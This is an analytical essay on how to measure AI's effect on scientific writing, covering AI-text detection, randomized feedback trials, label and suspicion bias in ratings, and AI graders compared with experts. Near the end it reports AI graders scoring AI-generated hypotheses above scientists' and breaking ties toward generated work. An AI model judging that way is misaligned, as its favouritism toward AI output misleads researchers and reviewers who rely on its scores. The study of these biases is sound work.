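Kusumegi and colleagues had to infer AI use from the text. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared word frequencies in the two versions, and used the differences to estimate how much of each later abstract came from a language model. They counted an abstract as AI-assisted if the estimate was above a threshold.

Random errors in this kind of detection make differences look smaller. Suppose a quarter of papers were written with AI help, and a detector catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 82% of the flagged papers would then be AI-assisted, compared with about 10% of the unflagged ones. If AI use changed the publication rate by 10 percentage points, the measured difference would be about 7 points.

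Non-random errors can push the result in either direction. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily. If those authors are also the more careful researchers, the flagged papers will make AI-assisted work look worse than it is. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) found that one widely used detection method had different false-positive rates for review articles and other papers. Current detectors also can't distinguish kinds of AI use, such as correcting grammar and drafting whole paragraphs.

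The words that mark AI-written text change over time. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that "delve", a marker of ChatGPT's style, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. A detector that relied on such words would show a fall in AI use even if more people were using AI.

Researchers can avoid having to detect AI-written text by comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, but they may then attribute older trends to AI. Bekkerman and colleagues found that scientific papers have used more and more technical terms since 2015, with no clear break after 2022. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but much of that similarity came from standard passages about licensing and authors' contributions. Most of the apparent change disappeared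 when the team filtered out 105 stock phrases.

Detection can also distort the dates of AI use. Kusumegi and colleagues counted an author as an AI user from the month of the first flagged abstract, and found that authors then posted 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the repository. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this dating rule can produce a rise by itself, because the month before an author's first flagged paper has no flagged papers by definition, and months with few papers are the most likely to have no flagged ones.

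For example, suppose an author who never uses AI posts one paper a month on average, at random times, and the detector flags 20% of papers at random. The author will average 0.8 papers in the month before the first flag and 1.0 a month after it, which looks like a 25% gain from AI. Renault and colleagues found about as large a rise when they flagged abstracts containing the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find" as when they used an AI detector.

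Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that their detector flags only 14.7% of papers, which limits the false gain. After subtracting the increase produced by flagging papers at random at the same rate, they still found about 13% more output (95% interval 7% to 18%). A more conservative comparison reduced this to about 7%. The association seems to be real but much smaller than first reported, and they do not claim that AI caused it. Authors may start using AI just when they have more results to write up.

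### Rating the text while holding the science fixed

In an experiment, researchers can assign AI help at random, so they don't have to guess who had it. They can also use research that is already finished, so that only the writing differs.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) took 45 published computer science papers and had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each. They randomly assigned 297 people with computing backgrounds to edit either human or AI abstracts, and offered a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Reviewers did not know whether an edited abstract had started as human or AI writing. When the editors didn't know either, reviewers accepted 73.0% of the edited human abstracts and 70.6% of the edited AI ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Editors worked differently when they were told the source.

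Editors changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. That could mean the AI drafts needed less work, or that smooth prose made editors less critical. Editors did find the AI abstracts more readable, and they made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable. But editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones.

The acceptance rule complicates the comparison. Reviewers rated each edited abstract against the published one from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equally good, and only scores above 50 counted as acceptance. An editor who received the published abstract and sensibly left it unchanged would probably have failed.

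Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used keystroke records from the same experiment to study what the editing achieved. According to software measures of style, the AI abstracts started with clearer sentences, but those sentences connected less well with one another. An average of about 300 edits per abstract did not remove these differences. Editing tended to improve weak passages and make strong ones worse, though part of this is probably regression to the mean. Even so, the number of edits is a poor guide to how much a text has improved.

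Blind ratings can also measure something other than uplift. In *ChatGPT-4 and Human Researchers Are Equal in Writing Scientific Introduction Sections* (Sikander, Baker and colleagues, 2023), eight blinded assessors compared 18 introductions by GPT-4 with published human ones. Nobody in the study wrote with AI help, so it does not measure uplift.

### Counting errors

People agree more easily about errors than about quality, and invented references are among the easiest errors to check. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (Arnold, Camp and colleagues, 2026) manually checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed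 that 30 were invented. At one annual conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked that part of the paper. A paper with no invented references may still be poor, and authors can use software to remove fake references without reading the real ones. A real reference can also fail to support the sentence that cites it. An uplift study could have experts check a random sample of factual claims and citations from each arm. It could report errors per 100 claims so that longer papers don't look worse just because they make more claims.

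### AI feedback on 31,000 preprints

AI can also help by criticising a draft. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with preprints first posted between January and June 2024. The researchers randomly chose about half of the papers and emailed their authors a link to an AI-written review, alternative titles and grammar corrections. The other authors received nothing. The analysis covered 31,020 papers that had not yet been revised when the feedback went out.

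Over the next month, papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 revised versions, compared with 0.039 in the control group. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but an absolute increase of only about one revision per 200 papers. The estimate includes authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger.

Some of the increase may have come from the email itself, since an email about a paper can remind its author to upload corrections they had already prepared. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but thought authors might dismiss it as spam. A short, general checklist for revising a preprint might have been a better comparison, because it would have given authors a reason to return to their papers without offering specific criticism.

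The increase was statistically significant for authors outside English-speaking countries, those earlier in their careers, those with fewer highly cited papers, and papers with fewer references, but not for the opposite groups. This pattern suggests that AI feedback helps most where other feedback is scarce. Establishing that the groups differ requires testing the difference directly, because a significant result in one group and not in another isn't enough.

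A higher revision rate doesn't show that the papers got better. A new version may correct a proof, fix a spelling mistake or add a claim that the data don't support. Wang and colleagues compared the texts and found inconclusive signs of more changes to substance. They did not have anyone rate the papers' quality.

Detecting an effect on quality ratings would have required a very large trial, because few papers were revised. Even if the feedback had made every revised paper a full standard deviation better, the average for the whole group would have risen by no more than 0.044 standard deviations, since at most 4.4% of the papers had a revision. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 8,100 papers per arm, even with perfectly reliable ratings. Rating only the revised papers would take far less work, but it would have the same flaw as comparing only finished projects, because the feedback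 affected which authors revised. A smaller trial in which all authors had already agreed to revise would avoid both problems.

The experiment also tracked later AI use. Among authors whose earlier abstracts showed little sign of AI, the estimated AI-written share of later abstracts was 15.0% in the feedback group and 14.2% in the control group. The detector makes mistakes here too, but random assignment should give both groups similar numbers of authors whose natural style resembles AI text.

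### AI feedback for peer reviewers

Peer reviews are also scientific writing, and vague ones are of little use to authors. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system on 44,831 reviews for ICLR 2025. The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked a random half of them for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent suggestions privately to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

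Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group. The first figure leaves out reviews that the system classified as already good enough, so the two are not directly comparable. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all reviews assigned to the feedback group, so the effect was at least 13 percentage points, which is still a large change in behaviour.

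| Outcome | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average words added to the review | 21 | 7 |
| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Average length of reviewers' answers, in words | 116 | 110 |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The differences in length are statistically significant, but the difference in acceptance is not. Longer replies could mean that authors had more useful criticism to answer, or just more criticism. Acceptance is a poor measure of review quality because better reviews should help good papers and expose bad ones, which could leave the overall acceptance rate unchanged.

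The only direct evidence about quality comes from a blind comparison of 100 reviews before and after revision, in which two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from cases where the reviewer had followed more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows only that reviews usually improved when reviewers took most of the advice. Measuring how much better the feedback group's reviews were than the control group's would require rating a random sample from both.

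### Grant proposals and the meaning of success

Grant decisions look like a more demanding test, because a panel of experts has to choose which projects to fund. *The Rise of Large Language Models*, the study that linked AI use to less original proposals, appeared in *PNAS* in August 2026. It used confidential proposals from two universities, including rejected ones, with about 1,600 submitted to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to NIH. It also used public summaries of both agencies' awards.

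Qian, Wang and their co-authors estimated AI use from word frequencies in each award's abstract. They measured distinctiveness as the abstract's average distance in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the abstracts within each year. Awards at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked lower for distinctiveness than awards at the 25th percentile, by about five points at NSF and about four at NIH.

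The study compared different proposals by the same investigator, so a lasting preference for safe topics cannot explain the result. Investigators might still use AI more for routine projects than for unusual ones, which could explain it. AI's tendency to use similar wording is a less likely explanation, because rewriting 2021 abstracts with a language model barely changed how distinctive they were.

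The four-point advantage in NIH funding comes from the same comparison of high and low AI use. Among NIH awards, higher use was also associated with about 5% more publications. Highly cited papers did not increase significantly, although one or two years is a short time for citations to build up. At NSF, AI use was not significantly associated with funding or publications. The NSF sample of proposals was less than half the size of the NIH one, so a modest link with funding would have been harder to detect.

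One possible explanation is that NIH reviewers favour projects that look familiar and easy to carry out, and that AI helps applicants present their work that way. The study did not test this. AI use may also become harder to detect. Times Higher Education reports that in July 2025 NIH said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, which gives applicants a reason to edit out signs of AI.

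A proposal that wins funding is not necessarily better than one that doesn't. Panels judge a description of work that hasn't been done yet, and they can reward clear writing or a conventional plan. Their budgets are also limited, so funding one applicant can mean rejecting another.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 grants, and each has a 20% chance. Half of them start using AI, which makes their proposals more persuasive but no better, and their success rate rises to 24%. They now win 12 grants, leaving eight for the other 50 applicants, whose success rate falls to 16%. A study comparing the two groups would find an eight-point advantage for AI users, although their success rate rose by only four points. If everyone then used AI, the success rate would return to 20%. The same applies to acceptance at a conference with a fixed number of places.

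To find out whether AI leads to better research, a study would have to follow the projects and judge their results, including how much they differ from one another.

### What the registered trials plan to measure

Hazra and colleagues registered their abstract-editing trial publicly and have published the results.

Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, registered a trial with about 400 economics students, who write short research proposals with or without AI. The outcomes are grammatical errors, logical coherence, expert ratings, completion time and output per unit of time. Output per unit of time needs careful interpretation because, if output means the expert rating, a proposal that scores 3 after one hour beats one that scores 4 after two. The registration also mentions scores for novelty and innovation, but leaves their definitions undecided.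 The trial was due to end in December 2025, and its registry entry lists no results.

*Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026) is a much longer registered trial with early-career economists. One arm gets a specialised tool that gives feedback on papers and the other uses general-purpose AI, so the trial will measure the advantage of the specialised tool, not the uplift from AI as a whole. The original outcomes were papers submitted, papers published, job satisfaction and work-life balance. The investigators later added journal decisions, such as rejection without review, and a quality score that the tool will give to papers from both arms. They treat that score as a sign of whether authors followed the tool's advice, not as a measure of scientific worth. The trial runs until mid-2028 and has no results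 yet.

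## What happens when raters or researchers know who used AI?

Raters may be able to tell where a proposal came from even after the names are removed, and this can change the score they give it. They may see an explicit label, such as the statement of AI use that some conferences now require. They may also notice a style they associate with chatbots, or content that points to one source, such as a detail about an instrument that only a few laboratories use. Participants in a trial know whether they have AI, and this can change how they work and what they produce.

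### The same work under different labels

Experimenters can isolate the effect of a label by showing raters the same text and varying only its stated source. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, know of no study that has done this with statements of AI use and human reviewers of scientific papers. They tested AI reviewers instead. They made several versions of each of 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, replacing the paper's statement of AI use with a different one in each version, and had six AI systems rate the versions from 0 to 10.

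Telling reviewers that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research did not significantly change their scores compared with telling them that the authors had used no AI. The average differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and no 95% confidence interval extended more than 0.21 points below zero, which rules out a large penalty from these reviewers for ordinary AI help.

Three of the six did mark papers down significantly, by 0.11 to 0.48 points, when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. All six marked papers down, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when it said that AI had done everything. Of the statements that disclosed AI use, only this last one didn't have the authors taking responsibility for the content, so the reviewers may have reacted partly to that omission.

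A small average penalty can still change many decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers as rated by one AI reviewer. When asked only for a rating, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its ratings by 0.19 points on average if a paper included the agent statement. Yet adding that statement to an accepted paper raised its chance of rejection by 18 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 33) compared with reviewing it again without the statement.

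The closest experiment with human readers of scientific text is *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning to read abstracts. Each abstract was the paper authors' original, a version of the original edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small model from 2024), or a new abstract that Llama wrote after reading the paper. Some readers were told the source, and the rest had to guess it.

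Trust in the human abstracts rose from 0.38 when readers had to guess the source to 0.78 when they were told it, on a scale from −2 to 2. Trust in the AI-edited abstracts rose from 0.28 to 0.83, while trust in the AI-written ones barely changed (0.51 to 0.54). Disclosure therefore raised trust in AI-edited abstracts by about 0.15 points more than in human ones, and in AI-written abstracts by about 0.37 points less. These are rough estimates from a small sample, and the paper does not test either difference directly. The readers who had to guess were also looking for signs of AI, which may have made them more critical of all the abstracts. When readers could compare all three versions of an abstract and knew which was which, 55% chose the AI-edited one. Those who had to guess showed no clear preference.

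Larger penalties come from experiments on other kinds of writing:

- Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, tested rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters couldn't tell human from AI text without labels, but they favoured text labelled as human by over 30% on the paper's preference score, even when the labels were the wrong way round.
- Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested literary passages on 556 people and 13 AI models. The people had a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards passages labelled as human, and the AI models had one of 34.3.
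- In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged the reasoning in short comments. They rated comments labelled "AI" 0.76 points lower overall than comments labelled "Human". For "Human+AI" the gap was 0.28 points, which could be due to chance, but for "AI+Human" it was 0.68.

The penalty seems to depend on how much of the work raters think the AI did. Leysen and colleagues cite similar evidence from news headlines, where an "AI-generated" label did harm mainly when readers took it to mean full automation. Researchers in an uplift study use AI to assist their work, so penalties measured with "AI-generated" labels probably exaggerate the risk to such a study. It is still unknown how large the penalty is when an experienced scientist reviews a colleague's AI-assisted proposal.

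### From suspicion to bias

Raters in a blinded study get no label, so any bias has to come from their guesses. Suppose raters change a score by δ whenever they suspect AI. They suspect it in a share s_A of the assisted work and a share s_H of the unassisted work. The average scores are then

assisted arm: true quality of assisted work + δ·s_A

unassisted arm: true quality of unassisted work + δ·s_H

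and subtracting one from the other gives

measured uplift = true uplift + δ(s_A − s_H).

If raters deduct 0.4 points when they suspect AI use, and suspect it in 65% of assisted and 35% of unassisted proposals, the bias is −0.4 × (0.65 − 0.35) = −0.12 points. A true gain of 0.15 points then appears as 0.03. If every proposal is accurately labeled, s_A is 1 and s_H is 0, so the bias is the full −0.4 points and the same gain appears as a loss of 0.25. Collecting more proposals would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

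The overall level of suspicion cancels out of the formula. If raters suspect AI in 90% of the work in both arms, every average falls by 0.36 points and the difference between the arms stays the same. This situation is becoming more realistic. Leysen and colleagues read 160 statements of AI use in papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and found none in which the authors said they had used no AI.

The formula assumes that suspicion lowers the score of every piece of work by the same amount, which may be false. According to Leysen and colleagues, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that human reviewers at a real conference gave weak papers lower scores if the text showed signs of AI, but did not do so for strong papers. The weak papers with obvious AI text may also have been more careless in other ways. But if the penalty does fall mainly on weak work, a trial with novices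 would be more biased than one with experienced researchers.

Comparing the scores of work that raters suspected of AI use with the scores of work they didn't can give a misleading estimate of δ. Raters may suspect AI because a text seems poor or unusually clear, and Akpinar and colleagues warn that their own results could reflect such reasoning. The two sets of scores would then differ even if suspicion changed none of them.

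Comparing published papers that disclose AI use with papers that don't is no better, because authors choose whether to disclose. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that, in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. An estimate of δ is free of this selection bias only if the labels are randomly assigned.

### How often do raters guess right?

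How well raters can tell who used AI varies a great deal between studies. In *The Lancet Digital Health*'s study of eye research, the specialists also tried to sort the ideas into those from researchers, from AI, and from researchers with AI. *Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?* reports a kappa of 0.09 for their sorting, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. With three groups of 35 ideas, this means the specialists were right about 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

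That figure can't be converted directly into s_A − s_H, because mistaking an idea from AI alone for one from a researcher who used AI counts as an error, yet a specialist who dislikes AI might mark down both kinds of idea.

Akpinar and colleagues' readers did about as badly, guessing correctly 35 times out of 98. They suspected some AI involvement in 22 of 33 AI-edited abstracts, 18 of 32 human ones, and only 13 of 33 that AI had written from scratch. One reader credited an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher". If suspicion lowers scores, mistakes like these would favour the AI-written abstracts in a comparison, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the pattern. *The Great AI Witch Hunt* (Hadan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and even smaller study, also found that 17 experienced peer reviewers struggled to tell human abstracts from ones that Google's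 Gemini had rephrased or written.

Four senior physicists and astronomers did much better in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a study led from Kavli IPMU in Japan. They read 32 one-page proposals for eight projects and correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones. Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

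Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, correctly identified whether each of the 32 proposals came from a human or an AI. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised every human proposal but only 67% of the AI ones. When an AI reviewer can always recognise the source, hiding the labels does not reduce the effect of any preference it has for human or AI work.

The human reviewers took tidy structure, round-number timelines, missing citations and fashionable machine learning terms as signs of AI. They associated specific citations, unusual jargon and the word "we" with people. Two reviewers sometimes interpreted the same feature in opposite ways. One reviewer guessed "AI" because they had already picked two humans. The AI reviewers named mostly the same clues but applied them consistently.

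Copy-editing would not remove several of those clues, such as a citation to a particular paper or a realistic range for a laser's pulse energy, because they are part of the content. The AI proposals were probably also easier to spot than AI-assisted work would be, because AI systems from mid-2025 wrote them in a single pass, prompted by students from outside the project's field. A researcher using AI would normally add the sort of detail that made the human proposals recognisable.

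Chen and colleagues trained a language model to distinguish the proposals of student teams that worked with AI from those of all-human teams. Instead of training it on the real proposals, they used artificial ones written by GPT-4.1, half based on the method in a published paper and half on the research question alone. The model classified the 70 real proposals with 66–67% accuracy, compared with 51% for always answering "AI". If the 70 proposals were independent, the 95% interval around 67% would run from about 56% to 78%, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because they came from only 35 teams. The study did not test how well people could do the same task.

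When the arms are the same size, raters with an accuracy of *a* have a gap in suspicion of 2*a* − 1, so raters as accurate as this model would have a gap of about 0.34. The table applies the bias formula to these detection rates, with an illustrative penalty of 0.4 points throughout.

| Comparison | AI suspected in AI work | AI suspected in human work | Gap | Bias if δ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
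| Any work with an accurate label | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Physics proposals, human reviewers | 79% | 28% | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| Student proposals, raters as accurate as the trained model | – | – | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| AI-edited and human abstracts | 67% | 56% | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| AI-written and human abstracts | 39% | 56% | −0.17 | +0.07 |

In the physics study, the human reviewers gave AI and human proposals almost the same average score, about 3.5 out of 5. Equal scores would mean that the proposals were equally good if there was no penalty, but that the AI proposals were really 0.2 points better if the penalty was 0.4 points. The study didn't vary the labels, so we can't tell which is true.

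### Ways to keep the source from affecting scores

**Rewriting everything in one style** removes many clues at once. Si and colleagues used a language model to do this before their reviewers saw any ideas. Chen and colleagues' results suggest it works only partly. When the proposals were put into a "unified" version, GPT-4.1's accuracy at detecting AI use fell from 67% to 60%, and the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an open model, fell from 64% to 47% without training. The trained version barely changed, from 67% to 66%, so it must have relied on clues that remained in the unified text.

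Rewriting can also remove part of the help a study is trying to measure. Suppose AI raises a proposal's score by 0.3 points, of which 0.1 comes from a better experiment and 0.2 from a clearer explanation. If a language model rewrites the proposals from both arms to be equally clear, only the 0.1 remains. This is appropriate for a study of ideas, but a study of proposal writing would lose most of the effect it is trying to measure.

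The rewriting model may also fix flaws in the science without flagging the change, for example by adding a missing control group, so someone has to compare each rewritten version with the original. If a study has enough raters for two groups, one group could score the originals and the other the rewritten versions. The difference between the two uplift estimates would reflect both the value of clearer writing and any bias from recognisable AI style.

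**A structured template** takes less effort and doesn't change the wording. The physics study required four headed sections, no more than five steps and fewer than 300 words on methods. ChatGPT then lightly corrected the grammar of the human proposals to remove obvious human mistakes. Reviewers still guessed the source correctly about three times in four. Some took a tight five-step structure as a sign of AI, although the template had set the five-step limit.

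A stricter template could require everyone to supply citations and numerical ranges. But it would also prompt researchers without AI to think of details they might have left out, giving them some of the help AI provides. Short templates also give raters less evidence about whether an experiment would work.

**Asking raters to guess the source** shows how well the blinding worked, though it doesn't prevent bias. Clinical trials often summarise such guesses with Bang's blinding index, which is the share of correct guesses in an arm minus the share of wrong ones. It is 0 if raters guess at random, 1 if they are always right and −1 if always wrong. For the physics reviewers it was 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 for AI proposals and 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 for human ones. When raters must answer either "AI" or "human", the average of the two indices equals s_A − s_H, here 0.51.

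Studies should report the index for each arm as well as the average, because raters who answered "AI" every time would score 1 in the AI arm and −1 in the human arm, for an average of 0. Akpinar and colleagues' readers suspected AI in more than half of both the AI-edited and the human abstracts, so the index was 0.33 for the AI-edited abstracts and about −0.13 for the human ones.

A high index means the ratings may be biased, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias, which also depends on δ. The index can also be high because AI helped. If AI makes proposals better and raters expect it to, they will guess that the best proposals were written with AI, and they will often be right.

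Raters should score the proposals before they are asked to judge the source of each one. The physics study asked its human reviewers for this judgment first, which put AI in their minds just before they rated the proposal. Scoring first made no significant difference to the AI reviewers' ratings, but the study didn't test that order with humans. Even if raters score first, those who are asked about the source after their first proposal will be watching for AI in the second, so it is safer to ask about all the proposals at the end.

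**Separate panels** avoid that problem. One panel scores proposals from both arms without any mention of AI, and another reads the same proposals and guesses which ones had AI help. This takes twice as much expert reading. The guesses may also overstate how much the scoring panel noticed, because the second panel was looking for signs of AI.

**Randomly varying the labels** is the only one of these methods that measures δ. Organisers label half of each arm's proposals "AI-assisted" and half "no AI", regardless of whether AI was used. If raters believe the labels, both arms' averages shift by δ/2, which cancels out when the arms are compared. The difference in average score between proposals with different labels then estimates δ. Leysen and colleagues could give an AI reviewer the same paper several times because it didn't remember the earlier versions. A human rater would remember them,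 so different people have to score the two versions.

Half of the labels are false, so organisers need ethical approval and have to tell the raters about the false labels afterwards. Experts may stop believing the labels if one plainly contradicts the text. Other raters may not take in the label they are shown. In *Label Over Logic?*, between 86% and 88% of people shown a "Human", "Human+AI" or "AI" label correctly reported the source they had seen. If the rest ignored the label, the measured effect would be about an eighth too small.

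### Participants know whether they have AI

Even when raters and analysts are blinded, participants still know which arm they are in, so part of a measured gain may come from what they expect AI to do for them. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed people running uplift studies, note that psychologists call this an expectancy effect.

People who know they have AI help may feel more confident or try harder. Whether that effect counts as an error depends on the study's purpose. A laboratory deciding whether to give its staff an AI system wants to know the total effect, including any extra confidence or effort. A government trying to learn what a model can do, or to compare results across studies, needs to separate the model's contribution from the effect of its users' enthusiasm.

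There is little evidence on how knowing about AI use changes researchers' work, but in an abstract-writing trial, Hazra and colleagues told half of the editors whether a person or AI had written each draft. These editors changed the human drafts less than uninformed editors did and the AI drafts about as much, so the two kinds of draft ended up with similar amounts of editing. The drafts were the same in both conditions, so a study that measured editing effort would have led to different conclusions depending on what the editors were told.

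People's expectations can also change during a study. Chen and colleagues surveyed the students who worked with AI before and after their project. On a five-point scale, the students expected a speed-up of 3.53 and later reported one of 3.21. Their rating of how helpful AI was for research design rose from 3.25 to 3.57. The group had only 19 students, and not all of them answered both surveys. Still, people in an afternoon-long trial may report first impressions that they would revise after a month of use.

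A trial could measure expectancy effects by giving everyone the same AI but telling half of them that it is the most capable available and the rest that it is an early prototype. Any difference between the two groups would come from the descriptions, though this again involves deceiving people. To make it harder for participants to tell which group they are in, a trial could instead give the control group an older model in an identical chat window. But it would then measure the newer model's advantage over the older one, which may be much smaller than the benefit of having AI at all.

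### When the control group uses AI anyway

Participants in the control group also know that they haven't been given AI, and they can often get it anyway. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected cheating to matter far more in AI trials than in drug trials, where patients in the control group probably can't obtain the drug. The risk is greatest when the control group has internet access. People in the same laboratory or class may also pass on what they have learned from AI, so control participants can benefit from a chatbot without using one.

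Suppose AI raises the scores of people who use it by 0.6 points. In the AI arm 90% use it, and so do 25% of the control arm. The difference between the arms is then

0.6 × (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.39 points,

which is about a third too low.

The interviewees suggested blocking AI websites, lending out restricted laptops, and separating the two groups by place or schedule. They also suggested monitoring the control group and offering an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Strict controls work best in short laboratory tasks. In a trial that lasts for months in people's own offices, they are harder to enforce and make the work less like ordinary research.

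Some of the interviewees' solutions involve removing people who broke the rules, but this can introduce a new bias. If control participants turned to AI because they were stuck, removing them leaves a stronger control group and makes the uplift look smaller. If the most resourceful control participants broke the rules, removing them leaves a weaker group and makes the uplift look larger.

It is safer to analyze everyone in their original arm and use the amnesty to estimate how many people used AI. Dividing the measured difference by the difference in AI use between the arms gives 0.39 / 0.65 = 0.6, the true effect in this example. The result depends on honest reports, so if only 15% of the control group admit to using AI, the same calculation gives 0.39 / 0.75 = 0.52.

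The correction also assumes that being assigned to an arm affects people only through their use of AI, and expectancy effects violate that assumption. If disappointment at missing out lowers the control group's average by 0.1 points, the measured difference rises to 0.49 and the corrected estimate to 0.75, which overstates AI's contribution by a quarter.

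## Can AI graders or researchers' own reports replace expert raters?

A study with two arms of 175 proposals and three raters per proposal needs 1,050 ratings. At twenty minutes per rating, that is 350 hours of specialists' time. An AI grader could rate the same proposals in an afternoon, and asking researchers how much AI helped them takes even less work. Both substitutes are useful, but both can introduce errors that more data does not remove.

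### Close scores in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues had four AI graders score the 70 proposals from student teams working with and without AI, and compared those scores with the human reviewers' average scores. They measured closeness by mean error, the average distance between a grader's score and the reviewers' average for the same proposal. They measured agreement on order by rank correlation, which is 1 if a grader ranks the proposals in the same order as the reviewers and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

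| Grader | Mean error, in points | Average bias, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order as the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | – | 0.58 | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | +0.23 | 0.42 | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | −0.83 | 0.46 | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | +0.03 | 0.39 | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | +0.34 | 0.28 | 59.8% |

GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, came closer to the panel's scores than a typical human reviewer did, but agreed less with the panel on which proposals were better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded proposals 0.83 points too low on average, but its scores had the highest rank correlation of the four.

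A small error is easy to get when scores bunch together. The panel's overall scores had a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so a grader that gave every proposal the panel's average score without reading them would be off by only about 0.44 points. Some models come close to this. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models mostly gave research ideas a 3 or 4 out of 5 for novelty and avoided calling any idea unoriginal.

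For an uplift study, a grader's ability to rank better work above worse matters more than how closely its scores match those of experts. If a grader is equally harsh to everyone, the harshness cancels out when the study subtracts one arm's average score from the other's.

The human benchmark for ordering proposals is inflated because each reviewer's score is included in the panel average. On a panel of three, even reviewers who scored at random would correlate with that average at about 0.58. The gap between 0.42 and 0.58 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 orders proposals worse than a reviewer would. The same overlap makes the reviewers' errors look smaller, so GPT-4.1's lead in how closely its scores match the panel average may be larger than it seems.

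AI graders also tend to use less of the scale. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR papers an average score of 4.3 with a standard deviation of 1.9, while a GPT model averaged 6.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. If a grader's scores for proposals span half the range that people use, a true gain of 0.3 points will appear as roughly 0.15.

### How well do newer graders agree with experts?

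In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six dimensions without knowing which system had produced each one. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Soundness was the only dimension on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

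*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) gives a similar result for choosing the better of two research reports. An AI grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The test used only ten pairs of reports, so the interval around 68% runs from 54% to 80%. In *Ideation Arena*, 14 AI graders matched experts' choices between proposals 60% to 73% of the time, and did worst on feasibility. Chen, Zhao and colleagues consider the graders unreliable substitutes for experts, though part of the mismatch may reflect disagreement among the experts.

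AI produced all the work in these three tests, so they can show whether a grader recognises the better of two AI ideas, but not whether it treats AI and human work alike.

AI graders do worse when the work they compare comes from different sources. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had AI graders score AI hypotheses and scientists' own for novelty. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36, and DeepSeek-R1 gave them 7.30 and 6.20 respectively. The study's 25,139 expert ratings did not support either gap. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that two experts agreed 60% of the time on how non-obvious GPT-5.5's research questions were by comparison, while agreement between people and AI graders fell as low as 22%. The graders tended to break ties in favour of the generated questions.

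### Errors that differ between arms

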